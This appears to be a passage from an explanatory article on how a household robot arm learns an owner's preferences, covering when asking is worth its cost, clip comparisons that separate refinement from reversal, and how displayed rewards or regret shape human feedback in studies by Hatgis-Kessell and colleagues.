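A question costs the owner time and patience, so the arm should ask only if the answer is likely to save more than that. Suppose a question costs 1 point and choosing the wrong side costs 10. After one contradicting choice, the probability that her preference had changed was 32 per cent, assuming that one answer in ten is wrong. The average costs are then:

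- keep pushing from the right: 0.32 · 10 = 3.2
- switch to the left: 0.68 · 10 = 6.8
- ask again and follow the answer: 1 + 0.1 · 10 = 2.

Asking is the least burdensome option. But after three contradicting choices, the probability that she prefers the left is 97 per cent, and one more question would be useless even if it were no burden. If she chose the right this time, the probability would fall only to 81 per cent, so the arm would switch to the left whatever she answered.

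The answer matters again if one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a mistaken push from the left could break a glass and incur a 100-point penalty, while the penalty for a mistaken push from the right is still 10. If she now chose the right, the arm would do better to stay there. One more question would therefore reduce the average penalty from about 2.5 points to 2.2, including the penalty for asking.

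### A question that separates refinement from reversal

To find out what the owner means, the arm should show her two pairs of clips, one with the table in its old place and one with the table where it is now. The clips in each pair should differ only in the side from which the arm pushes. Repeating "left or right?" may not settle what she means, because she would answer "left" whether she now preferred that side everywhere or wanted it only while the table was in the way.

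| Her choice with the table in its old place | Her choice with the table in its new place | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | reversal: the left replaces the right |
| Right | Left | refinement: the left applies only when the table is in the way |
| Right | Right | a slip, or a wish that has passed |

A third pair of clips, one with the drawer closed and one with it open, would check whether the task has changed. The arm could also ask her in words whether the new request always applies. That is quicker, but she would have to think of the exceptions herself, whereas the clips show her one.

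### Showing beliefs and shaping answers

The arm could also display what it has learned so far, such as "close the drawer after use, gently, always from the right". The owner could then correct any error that its questions had not covered. The arm's movements alone may not reveal enough, since Wang and colleagues found no evidence that legible motion helped people predict failures more accurately.

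However, what people see on a screen can change their answers. In the delivery game, people answered differently when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed them each path's total reward or regret. Reward functions learned from these answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the answers of a control group that saw neither number. With the largest sets of answers, though, the total-reward group only matched the control group.

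Those numbers came from the game's true reward, which no household robot has. An arm could display only its own estimates, which would still favour the right after nine answers for the right. Seeing them might push an owner who had just changed her mind back towards her old answer. Asking for her choice before showing the estimates would avoid this.

Training people to apply one of the two measures does not require the true reward during questioning. Both kinds of training changed people's answers as intended, but only training on regret led to better reward functions in a test with ten people per group, who each compared 50 pairs. Training on total reward led to comparatively poor learned behaviour. Answers that better fit the learner's assumptions are therefore not always more useful to it.

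One objection is that this shifts the burden from the programmer to the person giving feedback. The researchers reply that no model fits human choices perfectly, and that their methods change only how people express their wishes, not the wishes themselves. But in a new game, where training on regret no longer had an effect, participants who had received it reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method than those who had been taught total reward.

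An easier solution may be for the designer to start with the regret model, which people already follow more closely. In the same experiment's new game, the untrained group's answers fitted this model better than the trained group's answers fitted the total-reward model. The researchers also suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it, but they have not tested this.

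People also adapt to the learner without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted. An owner who thinks her robot arm is slow to learn might ask for "much gentler" when she wants only slightly gentler, or choose the left several times to make sure the choice registers. Her latest feedback would overstate what she wants. If the arm confirmed after her first request that it had understood, she would have less reason to exaggerate.
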